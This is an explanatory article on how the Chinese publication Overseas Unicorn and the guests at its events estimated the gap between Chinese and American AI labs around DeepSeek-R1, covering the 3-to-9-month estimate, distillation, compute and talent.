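# Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) on how far Chinese AI trails American AI

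## What is Overseas Unicorn, and whose views does it print?

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is a Chinese-language publication about AI companies. It is the research brand of Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing investment firm that Li Guangmi founded in late 2019 and still runs. It publishes long company studies, interviews with founders, quarterly surveys of the AI industry and a podcast.

Most of what the publication and its circle said about the gap between Chinese and American AI is in two texts from early 2025. Both concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had just caught the attention of the American industry. One is a set of notes from a private discussion that Li organised on 26 January 2025 (the January notes). The notes, which Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated in *DeepSeek* for the newsletter ChinaTalk, include an estimate that China trailed by 3 to 9 months. The other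 is an article credited to "Overseas Unicorns", with an added "s" (the DeepSeek essay). Both texts link the gap to the difference between labs that find new methods and labs that reproduce them.

### The firm behind the publication

F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, a partly machine-compiled profile in an investor database, describes the firm in detail, though its figures call for some caution. Li joined the technology and media team of the venture capital firm Sequoia China, now HongShan, after graduating in 2015, and founded Shixiang four years later. The firm has 11 to 50 employees, with offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and some staff in Silicon Valley. Its money comes from Chinese technology entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to invest in technology companies around the world. It mostly invests in large, late-stage companies and says it bases its investments on research.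 It publishes that research through Overseas Unicorn, which has put out nearly 200 reports so far. Li and Zhong Kaiqi, who leads AI research at the firm, present the quarterly surveys together.

Descriptions of the firm vary. Schneider and colleagues call it a venture capital firm "spun out from Sequoia China". The Low Down, a newsletter that also translated the January notes, calls it "an investment services company focused on deep research". The database entry Altss' *Shixiang* (2026) lists it as a multi-family office, a firm that manages the wealth of several families, but adds that it works more like a technology fund. "Spun out" suggests that Sequoia China set the firm up or separated it from its own business. Li's career, as F4 Fund records it, supports only the weaker claim that a former employee started a new company. Li has stayed on good enough terms with the old employer, now called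 HongShan, to speak at its AI Day in June 2025.

On 21 February 2024, Overseas Unicorn published a long interview with Yang Zhilin, head of the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*.

Overseas Unicorn compares AI labs and belongs to an investor, so that investor's holdings are relevant to its coverage. F4 Fund names four of more than twenty holdings: ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and DeepSeek both develop large AI models in China. Li has talked in public about a model portfolio that includes the American lab Anthropic, but the profile treats this as commentary, not a holding.

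Shixiang's stake in DeepSeek came well after the two texts. When Li's guests met in January 2025, DeepSeek had taken no outside money. Its first external round closed in mid-2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above 350 billion yuan, according to a regulatory filing reported in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Shixiang holds 5% of a partnership that held about 8.52% of DeepSeek, according to company registration records set out in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). That works out to roughly 0.43% of DeepSeek, worth about 1.5 billion yuan at the round's valuation, which matches F4 Fund's figure for Shixiang's investment. The percentage may have fallen since, because DeepSeek raised more money in November 2026, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial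 Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes.

Under the first round's unusual terms, investors in the partnership have no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Anything Overseas Unicorn has published about DeepSeek since mid-2026 therefore comes from a part-owner locked in for years. Its texts from early 2025 predate that stake. The profile gives no date for the ByteDance purchase, so the host may already have owned shares in ByteDance at the time of the January notes, which praise the company's research culture and business model alongside DeepSeek's.

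### DeepSeek-R1 and the terms of the comparison

Liang Wenfeng, who had founded the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, started DeepSeek in July 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, a low-cost model that works through problems step by step, and let anyone download it. A week later the share price of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI labs depend on, fell nearly 17% in one day, erasing close to $600 billion of market value. Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the fall to anxiety that a Chinese company could challenge American dominance in AI. The newsletter piece *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* argued at the time that China had already been catching up in generative AI and that the week only made this visible.

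The shock R1 caused is a poor measure of how far Chinese AI trails American AI. The DeepSeek essay attributes 30% of the sensation to the model's intelligence and 70% to DeepSeek's decision to make it openly available. The timing was also lucky. R1 arrived just before the Spring Festival, when Chinese apps often take off, and while OpenAI and its partners were promoting Stargate, a $500 billion plan for computing infrastructure that made DeepSeek's low spending look more striking.

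R1 is a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the approach with o1 in September 2024 but didn't explain how it worked. In DeepSeek's version, as the January notes describe it, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, and it suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It also needs a capable model to start from, since a model that never reaches a right answer gets no reward to learn from.

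R1 is also an *open-weight model*. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines or adapt it. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, so customers can use them only through those companies' services or their partners'. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it makes it hard to tell which developer deserves credit for them. The DeepSeek essay leaves open whether DeepSeek used large amounts of distilled data early in training, and says the result would be unremarkable if it did.

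American *export controls* restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which is why the number of chips a Chinese lab owns is disputed. The head of the American data company Scale AI had said DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. According to the January notes, that figure is wrong, and DeepSeek had about 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, all from before the ban.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in the world at a given date, and the *lag in months* is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. If an American model passes a certain score on a mathematics test in March and a Chinese one first passes it in September, the lag on that test is six months. The lag could be six months in mathematics and a year in writing software. Until a Chinese model reaches the same level, the full lag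 is unknown, but it is at least the time that has passed since the American model got there. The lag is also usually counted from the American model's release, and labs do not release everything they have. According to one remark in the January notes, OpenAI and others may have been holding back better models, in which case a lag between public models would understate the distance between the labs.

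### The January notes

Li's session took place in Beijing on a Sunday afternoon, six days after the release of R1 and the day before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Schneider and colleagues report that "dozens" of researchers, investors and practitioners attended, while The Low Down reports "more than 10 people". The guests agreed to make their discussion public, and a summary appeared on the Chinese platform WeChat. It has more than fifty short numbered points on subjects from training methods to share prices, none attributed to a named speaker.

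Geopolitechs' translation of the notes, *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, includes a disclaimer that the meeting was a private technical exchange and does not represent the position of any particular person or institution. ChinaTalk's version lacks this disclaimer, so a reader who knows only that version could easily take the notes for a joint statement or the host's opinion.

Some of the points in the notes conflict. According to one, R1's biggest surprise is that reasoning may no longer need supervised fine-tuning, which is training on prepared examples of good answers. Two points later, the notes describe R1 as essentially a product of supervised fine-tuning. The remarks can be partly reconciled, since DeepSeek also built a sister model, R1-Zero, without that step, but they seem to come from two people with different things in mind. The remarks on Stargate conflict more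 clearly. One calls the $500 billion figure OpenAI's attempt to throw itself a lifeline, and another defends it by arguing that exploring new methods is expensive. A sentence in the notes is evidence that someone in a well-informed group held a view, but it is unknown how many of the others agreed.

Translation adds a further difficulty. ChinaTalk put the technical points, numbers 18 to 48, behind a paywall, and Cosmia Nebula (2025), in *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek*, made a separate English version of them. Where several translations cover the same point they mostly agree, but not always. Point 10 concerns the long-run importance of computing power, and the three English versions part ways on it:

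| Translation | Point 10, on the long run |
|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Questions about computing power will remain |
| Geopolitechs | The computing landscape may not change drastically |
| The Low Down | Computing power will not be a limiting factor |

The first and last are close to opposites, and ChinaTalk's introduction presents its own version as a core conclusion of the meeting. All three agree that demand was strong and companies were short of computing power. ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs similarly disagree about the models that American labs were holding back. In ChinaTalk's version, DeepSeek's release may make it impossible to keep hiding them, while in Geopolitechs' version it may drive OpenAI and others to greater secrecy. The estimate of 3 to 9 months is better supported, because ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs give the same numbers.

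### The DeepSeek essay

The essay, titled "Several judgments on DeepSeek and the second half of intelligence" in English, has ten numbered "insights". The writer uses "I", offers thoughts from "the past half month", and invites readers to fill in a questionnaire before a small discussion about where the next breakthrough will come from. Li is a natural guess for the author, having just convened a meeting of that kind, but the English copy on the website Coinlive credits only the publication and doesn't link to a Chinese original.

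The essay's date has to be inferred from its contents. The writer treats OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, as already out and the full o3 as still to come, so the essay predates mid-April. The writer had also had only half a month to reflect since the excitement over R1 began, which makes February the most likely month. The writer, unlike the guests at Li's session, had therefore seen Nvidia's crash.

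The text has also circulated without a visible credit line. FiberMall's *Insights on DeepSeek and the New Era of AI*, on a vendor's blog, opens with the same argument in slightly smoother English but omits the first sentence, in which Overseas Unicorn says it has been discussing the "second half" of AI since the third quarter of 2024. The Coinlive copy is rougher and reads like machine translation. In it, DeepSeek "is not afraid of wearing shoes when barefoot", a garbled form of the Chinese saying that the barefoot need not fear those who wear shoes. The essay's rankings and arguments are still clear enough in these versions, but no conclusion should depend on their exact wording.

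### Whose view is whose

The DeepSeek essay can count as Overseas Unicorn's own view, since it was published under the publication's name and keeps a single voice throughout. The January notes record opinions that guests gave at a session organized by people in its circle. Li hosted the session, but that doesn't make the guests' opinions Li's or Overseas Unicorn's. In interviews, the answers are the interviewee's views.

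Treating a guest's answers as Overseas Unicorn's own view can misrepresent the publication. The translated *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* prints each question under the publication's name, followed by Yang's reply. Yang was confident that the principles behind the transformer, the design on which almost all current language models rest, would lead to artificial general intelligence. He also said that with a context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one billion, "today's problems will cease to be problems". A year later, Overseas Unicorn's own DeepSeek essay said that the field had reached the limit of the transformer and expressed hope that somebody would find its successor.

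## How far behind did it place Chinese labs, before and after DeepSeek-R1?

Overseas Unicorn and Shixiang discussed frontier models in public for almost two years before R1, but the only known estimate of the gap in months from their circle is the 3 to 9 months in the January notes, which came from a guest. The DeepSeek essay, a few weeks later, ranked labs but did not estimate the gap in months.

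### Before R1

The publication's podcast, 海外独角兽 (2023), began in March 2023 with an edited recording of a closed session on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Li Guangmi joined Chinese founders, investors and researchers to discuss GPT-4's limits, what software built around AI would look like, and whether open source was a false hope in the era of large models. The episode notes contain no estimate of how far China trailed.

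Between January and September 2024, the podcast published four conversations between Li and the business journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺). In January they asked who could compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and treated 2024 as the deciding year for Silicon Valley's model companies. In April they compared how the United States and China were building data centers. In June they discussed how the ranking of Chinese AI companies had changed over six months and what would decide which survived. The September episode, recorded two weeks before OpenAI released o1, predicted that reinforcement learning would become the next main way to improve models.

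Li was therefore following the technique behind R1 months before R1 existed, and was already sorting Chinese labs into tiers. The notes for the four episodes give no lag in months, so they don't support crediting Li with an estimate from before R1. A number may still have come up in the conversations, which run for about an hour or more.

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI and does not belong to Li's circle, did estimate the gap at the time, putting it at five months. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) covers the launch of Lee's new model, Yi-Lightning, on 16 October 2024. Yi-Lightning had come sixth in the world on LMSYS, a ranking in which people vote between answers from two unnamed models. It ranked ahead of the version of GPT-4o dated 13 May, almost exactly five months earlier, which is probably how Lee arrived at the figure. Lee was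 promoting a product, and the ranking measures which answers people like, so his estimate is weak evidence about the gap, though better evidence that some people in China already thought it was small.

### The estimate of 3 to 9 months

According to a passage near the end of the January notes, translated by Schneider and colleagues, people outside China had thought the country was two years behind, but DeepSeek's results put the gap at 3 to 9 months, or less in some areas.

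The speaker attributed the two-year figure to outsiders, without saying who they were. Neither Li nor Overseas Unicorn is known to have held that view, so the remark doesn't show that the publication cut its own estimate from two years to a few months. The figure is best read as a description of the mood abroad, because the remark appears in a passage about the outside world noticing Chinese AI, and a large starting figure makes DeepSeek's achievement look bigger.

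The speaker gave no method for the range and named no pair of models, test or dates. Release dates allow a rough check, but the gap varies widely depending on which American model it is measured from.

| American model | DeepSeek's model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Preview of R1, 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
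| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 227 days |

The 130 days (just over four months) between o1-preview and R1 is the only figure for reasoning models that falls inside the range. It measures how long DeepSeek took to turn a method that OpenAI had shown but not explained into a finished model. It works less well as a measure of lag, because R1 was stronger than o1-preview, and DeepSeek's own preview had roughly matched o1-preview on mathematics by November.

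R1's real counterpart was the full o1, which came out 46 days earlier and which R1 roughly equaled on mathematics and programming tests. That fits the guest's remark that the gap was shorter in some areas. But the 46-day figure somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag, since OpenAI had shown an early version of o1 in September.

The upper part of the range makes more sense for ordinary language models. DeepSeek presented V3, the general model behind R1, as comparable to GPT-4o, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. The guest may have had both kinds of model in mind, in which case 3 to 9 months is a fair summary for late January 2025. That range is also close to the seven-month average lag since 2023 that the research group Epoch AI calculates from a broader index of capabilities.

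Kai-Fu Lee's later rough estimates also varied with the choice of milestone. In an interview on the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase), he put the gap at three months at the time of DeepSeek's release and perhaps 12 months once Google's Gemini had taken the lead, with an average of about six. A range of 3 to 9 months could likewise be out of date after the next strong American release.

### Matching o1 was not the same as matching OpenAI

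When R1 appeared, o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had previewed a successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, and released the smaller o3-mini eleven days after R1. DeepSeek had not yet matched o3 in January 2025, so the length of its lag behind that model was still unknown.

According to the January notes, DeepSeek had also given up multimodality (work with images, sound and video as well as text) to concentrate on language. Guests said that catching up was easier in pure reasoning than in multimodal models, and one suggested that China could follow in multimodality next. R1 caught up in an area that suited a fast follower, so its six-week gap doesn't show how far behind Chinese labs were in other areas.

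One guest doubted that R1 had extended what models could do, comparing it with consensus, a method in which a model answers the same question many times, here 32, and the most common answer is chosen. In Geopolitechs' version, R1 spends a similar amount of computing on one long attempt instead of many short ones. On this view, R1 makes a known level of ability easier to reach without raising it. That is a harsh judgment on a model that had roughly equaled o1, and much of it would apply to o1 too. But the guest's doubt does show that the group was less united in admiring R1 than the estimate of 3 to 9 months suggests.

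### The essay's ranking

Overseas Unicorn opened its DeepSeek essay by asking whether DeepSeek had surpassed OpenAI, and answered no. It placed DeepSeek clearly above Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, but "still far away from the first-tier players", which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The ranking doesn't divide neatly by country, since DeepSeek is below three American companies but above a fourth, Meta. The January notes contain a report that Meta was trying to reproduce DeepSeek's work, so on that project the American lab was following the Chinese one.

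The essay's main example is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The writer called it powerful, cheaper than DeepSeek's model and able to handle every kind of input, and thought outsiders underrated it because Google had kept it closed. The price comparison matters because much of the excitement over DeepSeek was about its low price. But Gemini 2.0 Flash is a slightly weak test of the gap in reasoning, because it was a fast general-purpose model, more like V3 than R1.

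How much Gemini's breadth matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. One guest in the January notes thought multimodality did little to make models more intelligent, and someone who agrees will discount most of Google's advantage. The essay's writer evidently disagreed. A customer who needs a model to read charts or watch video would also value that breadth, even if the guest is right about intelligence.

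The essay described o1 as a riddle that OpenAI had set for the industry and R1 as the first public solution. Few people had been working on reasoning models before, and R1 gave everyone else a route to follow. But the essay said R1 "cannot be called a paradigm-level innovation", because OpenAI had found the approach first.

The writer also thought it would be hard for anyone to overtake the top three while all of them were building on the transformer. The writer made one exception, saying DeepSeek would have a chance of passing the best models in the world if the method behind R1-Zero, the sister model that learned to reason without prepared examples, proved reliable.

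One line in the essay, apparently a chart caption, seems to contradict the rest. It says that DeepSeek "caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in one year", and it appears in both the Coinlive and FiberMall copies. Without the chart, it is hard to know what the line refers to. It may mean scores on particular tests, where "caught up" would be defensible. The caption shouldn't outweigh the body of the essay, which argues the opposite at some length.

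### Developers stayed with Claude

Both texts judge everyday use by looking at programmers who pay for models and can easily switch between them. According to a section heading in the January notes, developers were "not yet" leaving closed models for DeepSeek. The leading closed models were better at following instructions about code. Anthropic had also trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet specifically to use tools, for example to run a search or call another program, which made it a good basis for *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps. DeepSeek had not yet focused on this. One guest added that R1 offered most users little more than an earlier DeepSeek model, and sometimes reasoned its way to a wrong answer where the older model had been right.

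The essay also cites Cursor, a code editor whose users can choose among models from several companies. Some users found R1 worse than Sonnet, people at Cursor agreed, and a high proportion of customers kept choosing Sonnet. This evidence is better than a test score in that users were judging the models on their own work, but it is secondhand and comes without numbers. Habit might explain part of the preference for Sonnet, but the essay's writer argued, when discussing chatbots, that users drop a product as soon as a smarter one appears. If that is right, programmers stayed with Sonnet because R1 wasn't better for their purposes.

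Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. About seven months later, when Li's guests met on 26 January 2025, DeepSeek still had no model that programmers preferred to Sonnet. The gap is three months if counted from Anthropic's October upgrade to Sonnet. Both figures are minimums, because DeepSeek had not yet caught up.

In October 2024, Yi-Lightning ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the LMSYS votes, so a Chinese lab had already passed Sonnet on one measure. Three months later, DeepSeek could not displace Sonnet among programmers. Sonnet's advantage was in a day's work in a code editor, which a popularity vote on short answers doesn't test.

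DeepSeek was not alone in trailing Sonnet. The essay asked why GPT-4o had never caught up with Sonnet in coding and agent work, and speculated that Anthropic had used a lot of reinforcement learning while building the underlying model. If OpenAI was also behind, this part of the gap was Anthropic's lead over everyone, and only partly an American lead over China.

### Can "3 to 9 months" and "far behind" both be right?

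Both assessments can be right because they measure different things. The guest's range estimates the time gap between countries, while the essay's "far" describes how one company compares with three others across everything they make. DeepSeek could be six weeks behind o1 in mathematics, seven months or more behind Sonnet in tool use, and not competing in video.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in practice. The essay argued that a model only 5 to 10% better would have its lead multiplied many times over in agents, because an agent has to get a long series of steps right. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and another 90%, and neither can repair a mistake. On a task of 20 steps, the first finishes about 36% of the time and the second about 12%. The weaker model might need only a few months to gain those five points, but until then it would fail far more often.

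The two claims would conflict if 3 to 9 months were the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI as whole companies. Nothing in the notes supports so broad a reading, and the guests' remarks about Claude count against it. The essay's ranking is a better guide to what Overseas Unicorn believed in early 2025, because it is the publication's own and covers more than one kind of model.

### Later in 2025 and 2026

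The estimates end with the DeepSeek essay. Li and Zhang Xiaojun continued their conversations, and Li described an "AI War" between two alliances, one around OpenAI and one around Google, in 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *127. 大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), from 24 December. The published summary is about competition between large companies and new research labs and has no figure for China's lag.

Shixiang also issued an annual forecast at the end of 2025, with 20 predictions for 2026. 海外独角兽 quoted one of them in its April 2026 episode, that "we may be the last generation of white-collar workers". In the same episode, Shixiang's staff predicted that cheap models would process 80% of tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for AI, while 80% of spending would go to the top fifth of models. That implies that models even slightly behind the best would earn far less. However, the episode notes don't sort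 the models by country, and the podcast's stated focus is Silicon Valley, so the lack of any mention of the lag is weak evidence of what the staff thought.

The closest thing to a later estimate came from the speakers on a panel that Li moderated in Beijing in January 2026, which DeepSeek did not attend. Tang Jie of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI said the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) summarizes the speakers' view as a chance of no more than 20% that China will take the lead. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, one speaker blamed a reluctance among wealthy Chinese to back risky products, but thought this was changing.

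Those are the views of rival developers, and Li only asked the questions. Tang gave no number of months, and a 20% chance of leading in the future can't be converted into a present lag. Comparing these remarks with the figure of 3 to 9 months from a year earlier therefore doesn't show whether Overseas Unicorn's own view changed.

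## What did it think sets the size of the gap?

The guests at Li Guangmi's session attributed the gap mainly to the kind of work each side did. American labs were searching for new methods, while Chinese labs were reproducing the ones that worked, which is cheaper and faster but keeps them behind the labs that find the methods. The DeepSeek essay accepted most of this but gave more weight to computing power. Chinese developers who spoke about the gap in 2026 mostly agreed with the essay.

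### A tenth of the compute

The January notes compare progress in AI to a step function, a graph that runs flat and then jumps. It jumps when somebody finds a method that works, as OpenAI did with o1. A lab that arrives later supposedly needs only a tenth of the computing power to reach the same step. The summary, which Shixiang's staff compiled, uses this ratio as a heading, but none of the remarks in it explain where the number came from.

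One guest explained why followers save so much. Getting from o1 to R1 may not have been easy, but DeepSeek knew from the start what the finished model should look like and could check for the same signs along the way. A leading lab doesn't know which direction is right, so it also pays for the attempts that fail.

Suppose ten directions look promising, each takes 10 units of compute to try, and only one works. The explorer tries them all and spends 100 units. Once it releases the result, the follower tries only the direction that worked and spends 10, so it is behind by roughly the time one attempt takes. For the next step there are ten new directions. The explorer again has enough compute to try them all, but the follower has enough for only one, so it has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly, and even then it only draws level. The follower therefore catches up quickly each time but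 almost never leads. In the Chinese text that Cosmia Nebula reproduces, the follower doesn't have to spend compute on exploring but is "always only chasing".

The tenfold saving depends on the explorer having spent nine-tenths of its compute on failures. If most of the bill is for the successful training run, the follower has to pay most of it too:

| Type of step | Failed attempts | Successful run | Explorer spends | Follower spends |
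|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to find, cheap to build | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Easy to find, costly to build | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

A follower with 10 units can't take the second kind of step until it finds more chips or a more efficient way to train. R1 was closer to the first kind, because DeepSeek already had V3 to build on and, according to one guest, the remaining task was not especially hard. According to the notes, exploring with 10,000 chips might work no better than with 1,000, but a lab with only 100 would probably fail because each attempt would take too long.

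The example also assumes that nobody can guess which direction is best. A lab with better judgment or engineering could sometimes get ahead with less compute, and at least one guest seems to have thought this had already happened. In the Chinese text, the estimate of 3 to 9 months is followed by a remark that China was "even stronger in some respects", which Schneider and colleagues translated as an even shorter gap. The speaker didn't say which respects, but saving on hardware is a plausible one, since the guests thought much of DeepSeek's published work was about that.

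### Distillation and the next idea

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the cheapest way to follow the leading labs. Several guests thought it worked well in the short term, and one suggested that making good distilled models could be a business in itself. They also thought it limited how far a lab could get. A distilled model's answers vary less, and a lab "definitely" can't pass OpenAI by distillation.

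The loss of diversity matters because reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the best of its varied attempts. If all the attempts resemble the teacher's, there are fewer unusual ones to reward. The student also gets the teacher's answers without the system of rewards that produced them. One guest warned that a lab that only distills o1 or R1 and never builds its own way of checking answers will depend on distillation more and more. Another thought such a lab would struggle with the next generation of methods because it had never dealt with the hard technical problems itself.

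This ceiling applies to labs that only distill. A lab could start by training on a stronger model's answers, then train further with its own rewards and surpass that model. The DeepSeek essay allows for this. In FiberMall's copy, the writer thinks distillation is unlikely to produce a base model better than the best existing one, but guesses that R1 was strong because of a very good reward model, which scores answers during training.

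Chinese labs apparently kept distilling after R1. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million conversations through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to the entry for Anthropic's report in Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of conversations doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from distillation.

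Near the end of the January notes, a guest concluded that China was still reproducing other people's technical solutions while OpenAI had introduced reasoning, so the next gap would depend on who could "propose the next reasoning". The notes take their title from this idea that vision matters more than technology. That view doesn't settle how much compute a lab needs to find the next idea.

### DeepSeek's chips and the export controls

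The guests estimated from public information that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, not the 50,000 chips that Scale AI's head had claimed. They thought the company was careful to follow the rules.

The best later evidence is a record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with DeepSeek's investors, which leaked in July 2026. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the record when Zhang reported on it for the business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The meeting was probably in May or June, because in the Chinese transcript Liang expects a model release around the end of June.

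Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and that most had arrived in the previous month or two, so it probably had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. An A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, so the guests' count comes to roughly 6,000 H-series chips, which fits. Even if all 50,000 chips in Scale AI's figure had been A100s, they would have equaled about 16,000 H-series chips, far too many for most of the 20,000 to be new. DeepSeek could have retired or rented out chips in between, but the guests' figure still fits the transcript better.

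It gives less support to their view of DeepSeek's compliance. When explaining why big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, Liang said that DeepSeek "can buy some non-compliant cards". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also highlights this remark. The remark concerns 2026 and doesn't show that DeepSeek broke any rules before R1, but it makes the guests' assurance harder to accept.

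The guests thought the export controls had shaped how Chinese labs work. One said AI can be improved by getting more from existing hardware or by adding hardware, and that restrictions left China with only the first option. For example, DeepSeek mostly trained with numbers stored in 8 bits, while American labs mostly used 16-bit numbers, which take twice the memory. Another guest called the American way of using chips extravagant. A third predicted that technologies the United States had blocked would become fiercely competitive in China once somebody there made a breakthrough.

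Even so, the guests did not expect chips to matter less. The Chinese text is fairly clear that DeepSeek's success would have no long-term effect on computing power, although everyone would think about efficiency in the short term. The three English translations disagree about the long-term effect, and Geopolitechs' version is the closest to the Chinese. Every company was still short of chips, and one guest thought DeepSeek could do better work if it had 100,000 or 200,000 of them.

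The essay's writer went further, arguing that DeepSeek had brought everyone to the same starting line by publishing R1's method, and that exploring beyond it would take ten times as many chips or more. If researchers everywhere were equally good, the writer reasoned, more chips would allow more experiments, so the contest might "come back to the competition in compute". As in the example of the ten directions, the lab that can test more of them is more likely to find the next step.

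The essay also gives a figure for the difference in resources, but its translations differ on who has more. The passage is about the response of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to DeepSeek. In FiberMall's version, models 30 to 50% better might not save the situation for the three labs because "the opponent has 10-30 times more resources", which literally means that DeepSeek has more. In the Arabic version on Coinlive, "they", apparently the three American labs, have 10 to 30 times more. The context strongly favors the Arabic version. DeepSeek, with some 13,000 older chips, did not have ten times Google's resources, and a 30 to 50% improvement is unimpressive from labs with far more resources.

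### What Chinese developers said in 2026

A year after R1, leading Chinese researchers described a similar difference in compute. At the Beijing summit on 10 January 2026 where Li moderated a panel, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing resources were 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to Particle News' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking US*. Lin also said Chinese companies needed most of their capacity to serve existing customers, leaving little for research on the next generation. The difference in compute for experiments could therefore be larger than the difference in chips.

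Lin thought there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would pass OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening, because American labs had models they hadn't disclosed. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports that the speakers as a group also warned that the gap with the best closed American models was still wide and could grow.

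Compute was only part of their explanation. Stellar Moments' *Can China's AI Lead the World in the Next Five Years?* (2026) summarizes the panel's view of the bottleneck as computing power and a "spirit of adventure". The second is close to the January notes' point about vision. A lab under pressure to deliver something certain will follow a proven method even when it has the chips to try a new one.

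In Zhang's report, Liang told the investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," and that differences in talent, models and applications all came down to computing power. Liang estimated that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text they processed, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. American labs rarely publish such figures, so the American number is an informed guess.

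DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s to train a model that large, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allotted it 16,000, or 8% of the Huawei chips it would need. Liang thought four Huawei chips could replace one GB300, but that Huawei was about two years behind and couldn't make enough. DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it had the resources to train, and Liang had seen no sign that making them larger would stop improving them.

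This is the costly kind of step, where knowing what works saves little. A Chinese lab can know that a model with 800 billion active parameters works and still be unable to build one. The tenfold discount may have been about right for R1, but it would shrink as the final training run made up more of the total cost. Followers would then take longer to catch up, even if they were as skilled as before.

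Liang's estimates of DeepSeek's own lag varied more than the news reports suggest. Zhang gives 12 to 18 months, with DeepSeek using a twentieth of the American compute. In the transcript, Liang offers 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally sums it up as two years, or one to two. DeepSeek aimed to cut the lag to six or even three months while using a larger fraction of America's compute. Liang called overtaking the Americans in every area unrealistic while compute differed by an order of magnitude, but thought it possible in a few chosen areas. He also saw an advantage in being behind, because it gave DeepSeek more time to find clever methods.

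Two of Liang's other answers don't fit the claim that compute explains everything. Chinese labs were seriously weak in high-quality labeled data (examples that skilled people have prepared or checked). Liang said this wasn't due to a lack of money or chips. The labs had started this work in earnest only about half a year before, and it takes time. About half of DeepSeek's most important researchers were labeling data. The January guests had already noticed how seriously DeepSeek took this work, and had heard that Liang did some of it himself.

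The other answer was about the resources that exploration needs. An investor asked how DeepSeek divided its resources between proven methods and continual learning, the unsolved problem of getting a model to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Liang answered that such research needed ideas but very few chips, and compared it to drawing lots, which anyone can do. The January guests had called exploring the next generation the most resource-intensive work of all. Both could be right about different stages, since proving an idea at full size may take far more chips than coming up with it. If Liang is right about the first stage, a lab with few chips has a better chance of making the next discovery than the worked example suggests.

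Liang also had a reason to stress chips, having just raised a large sum to buy them. The transcript is still useful evidence because much of it is unflattering to DeepSeek and because Lin had publicly described the same shortage months earlier.

### Talent

The January guests were struck that DeepSeek's team was mostly bright young people from Chinese universities. One said investors usually back the most senior team they can find, but DeepSeek suggested that people who work well together can become excellent over time. Losing one of them to a rival probably wouldn't do much damage. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), the company had an unwritten rule of rejecting candidates with more than eight years' experience and hiring those with more than five only if they were outstanding. At the end of the DeepSeek essay, the writer says that DeepSeek had increased their confidence in China's AI talent,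 a point included in the Coinlive copy but not in FiberMall's.

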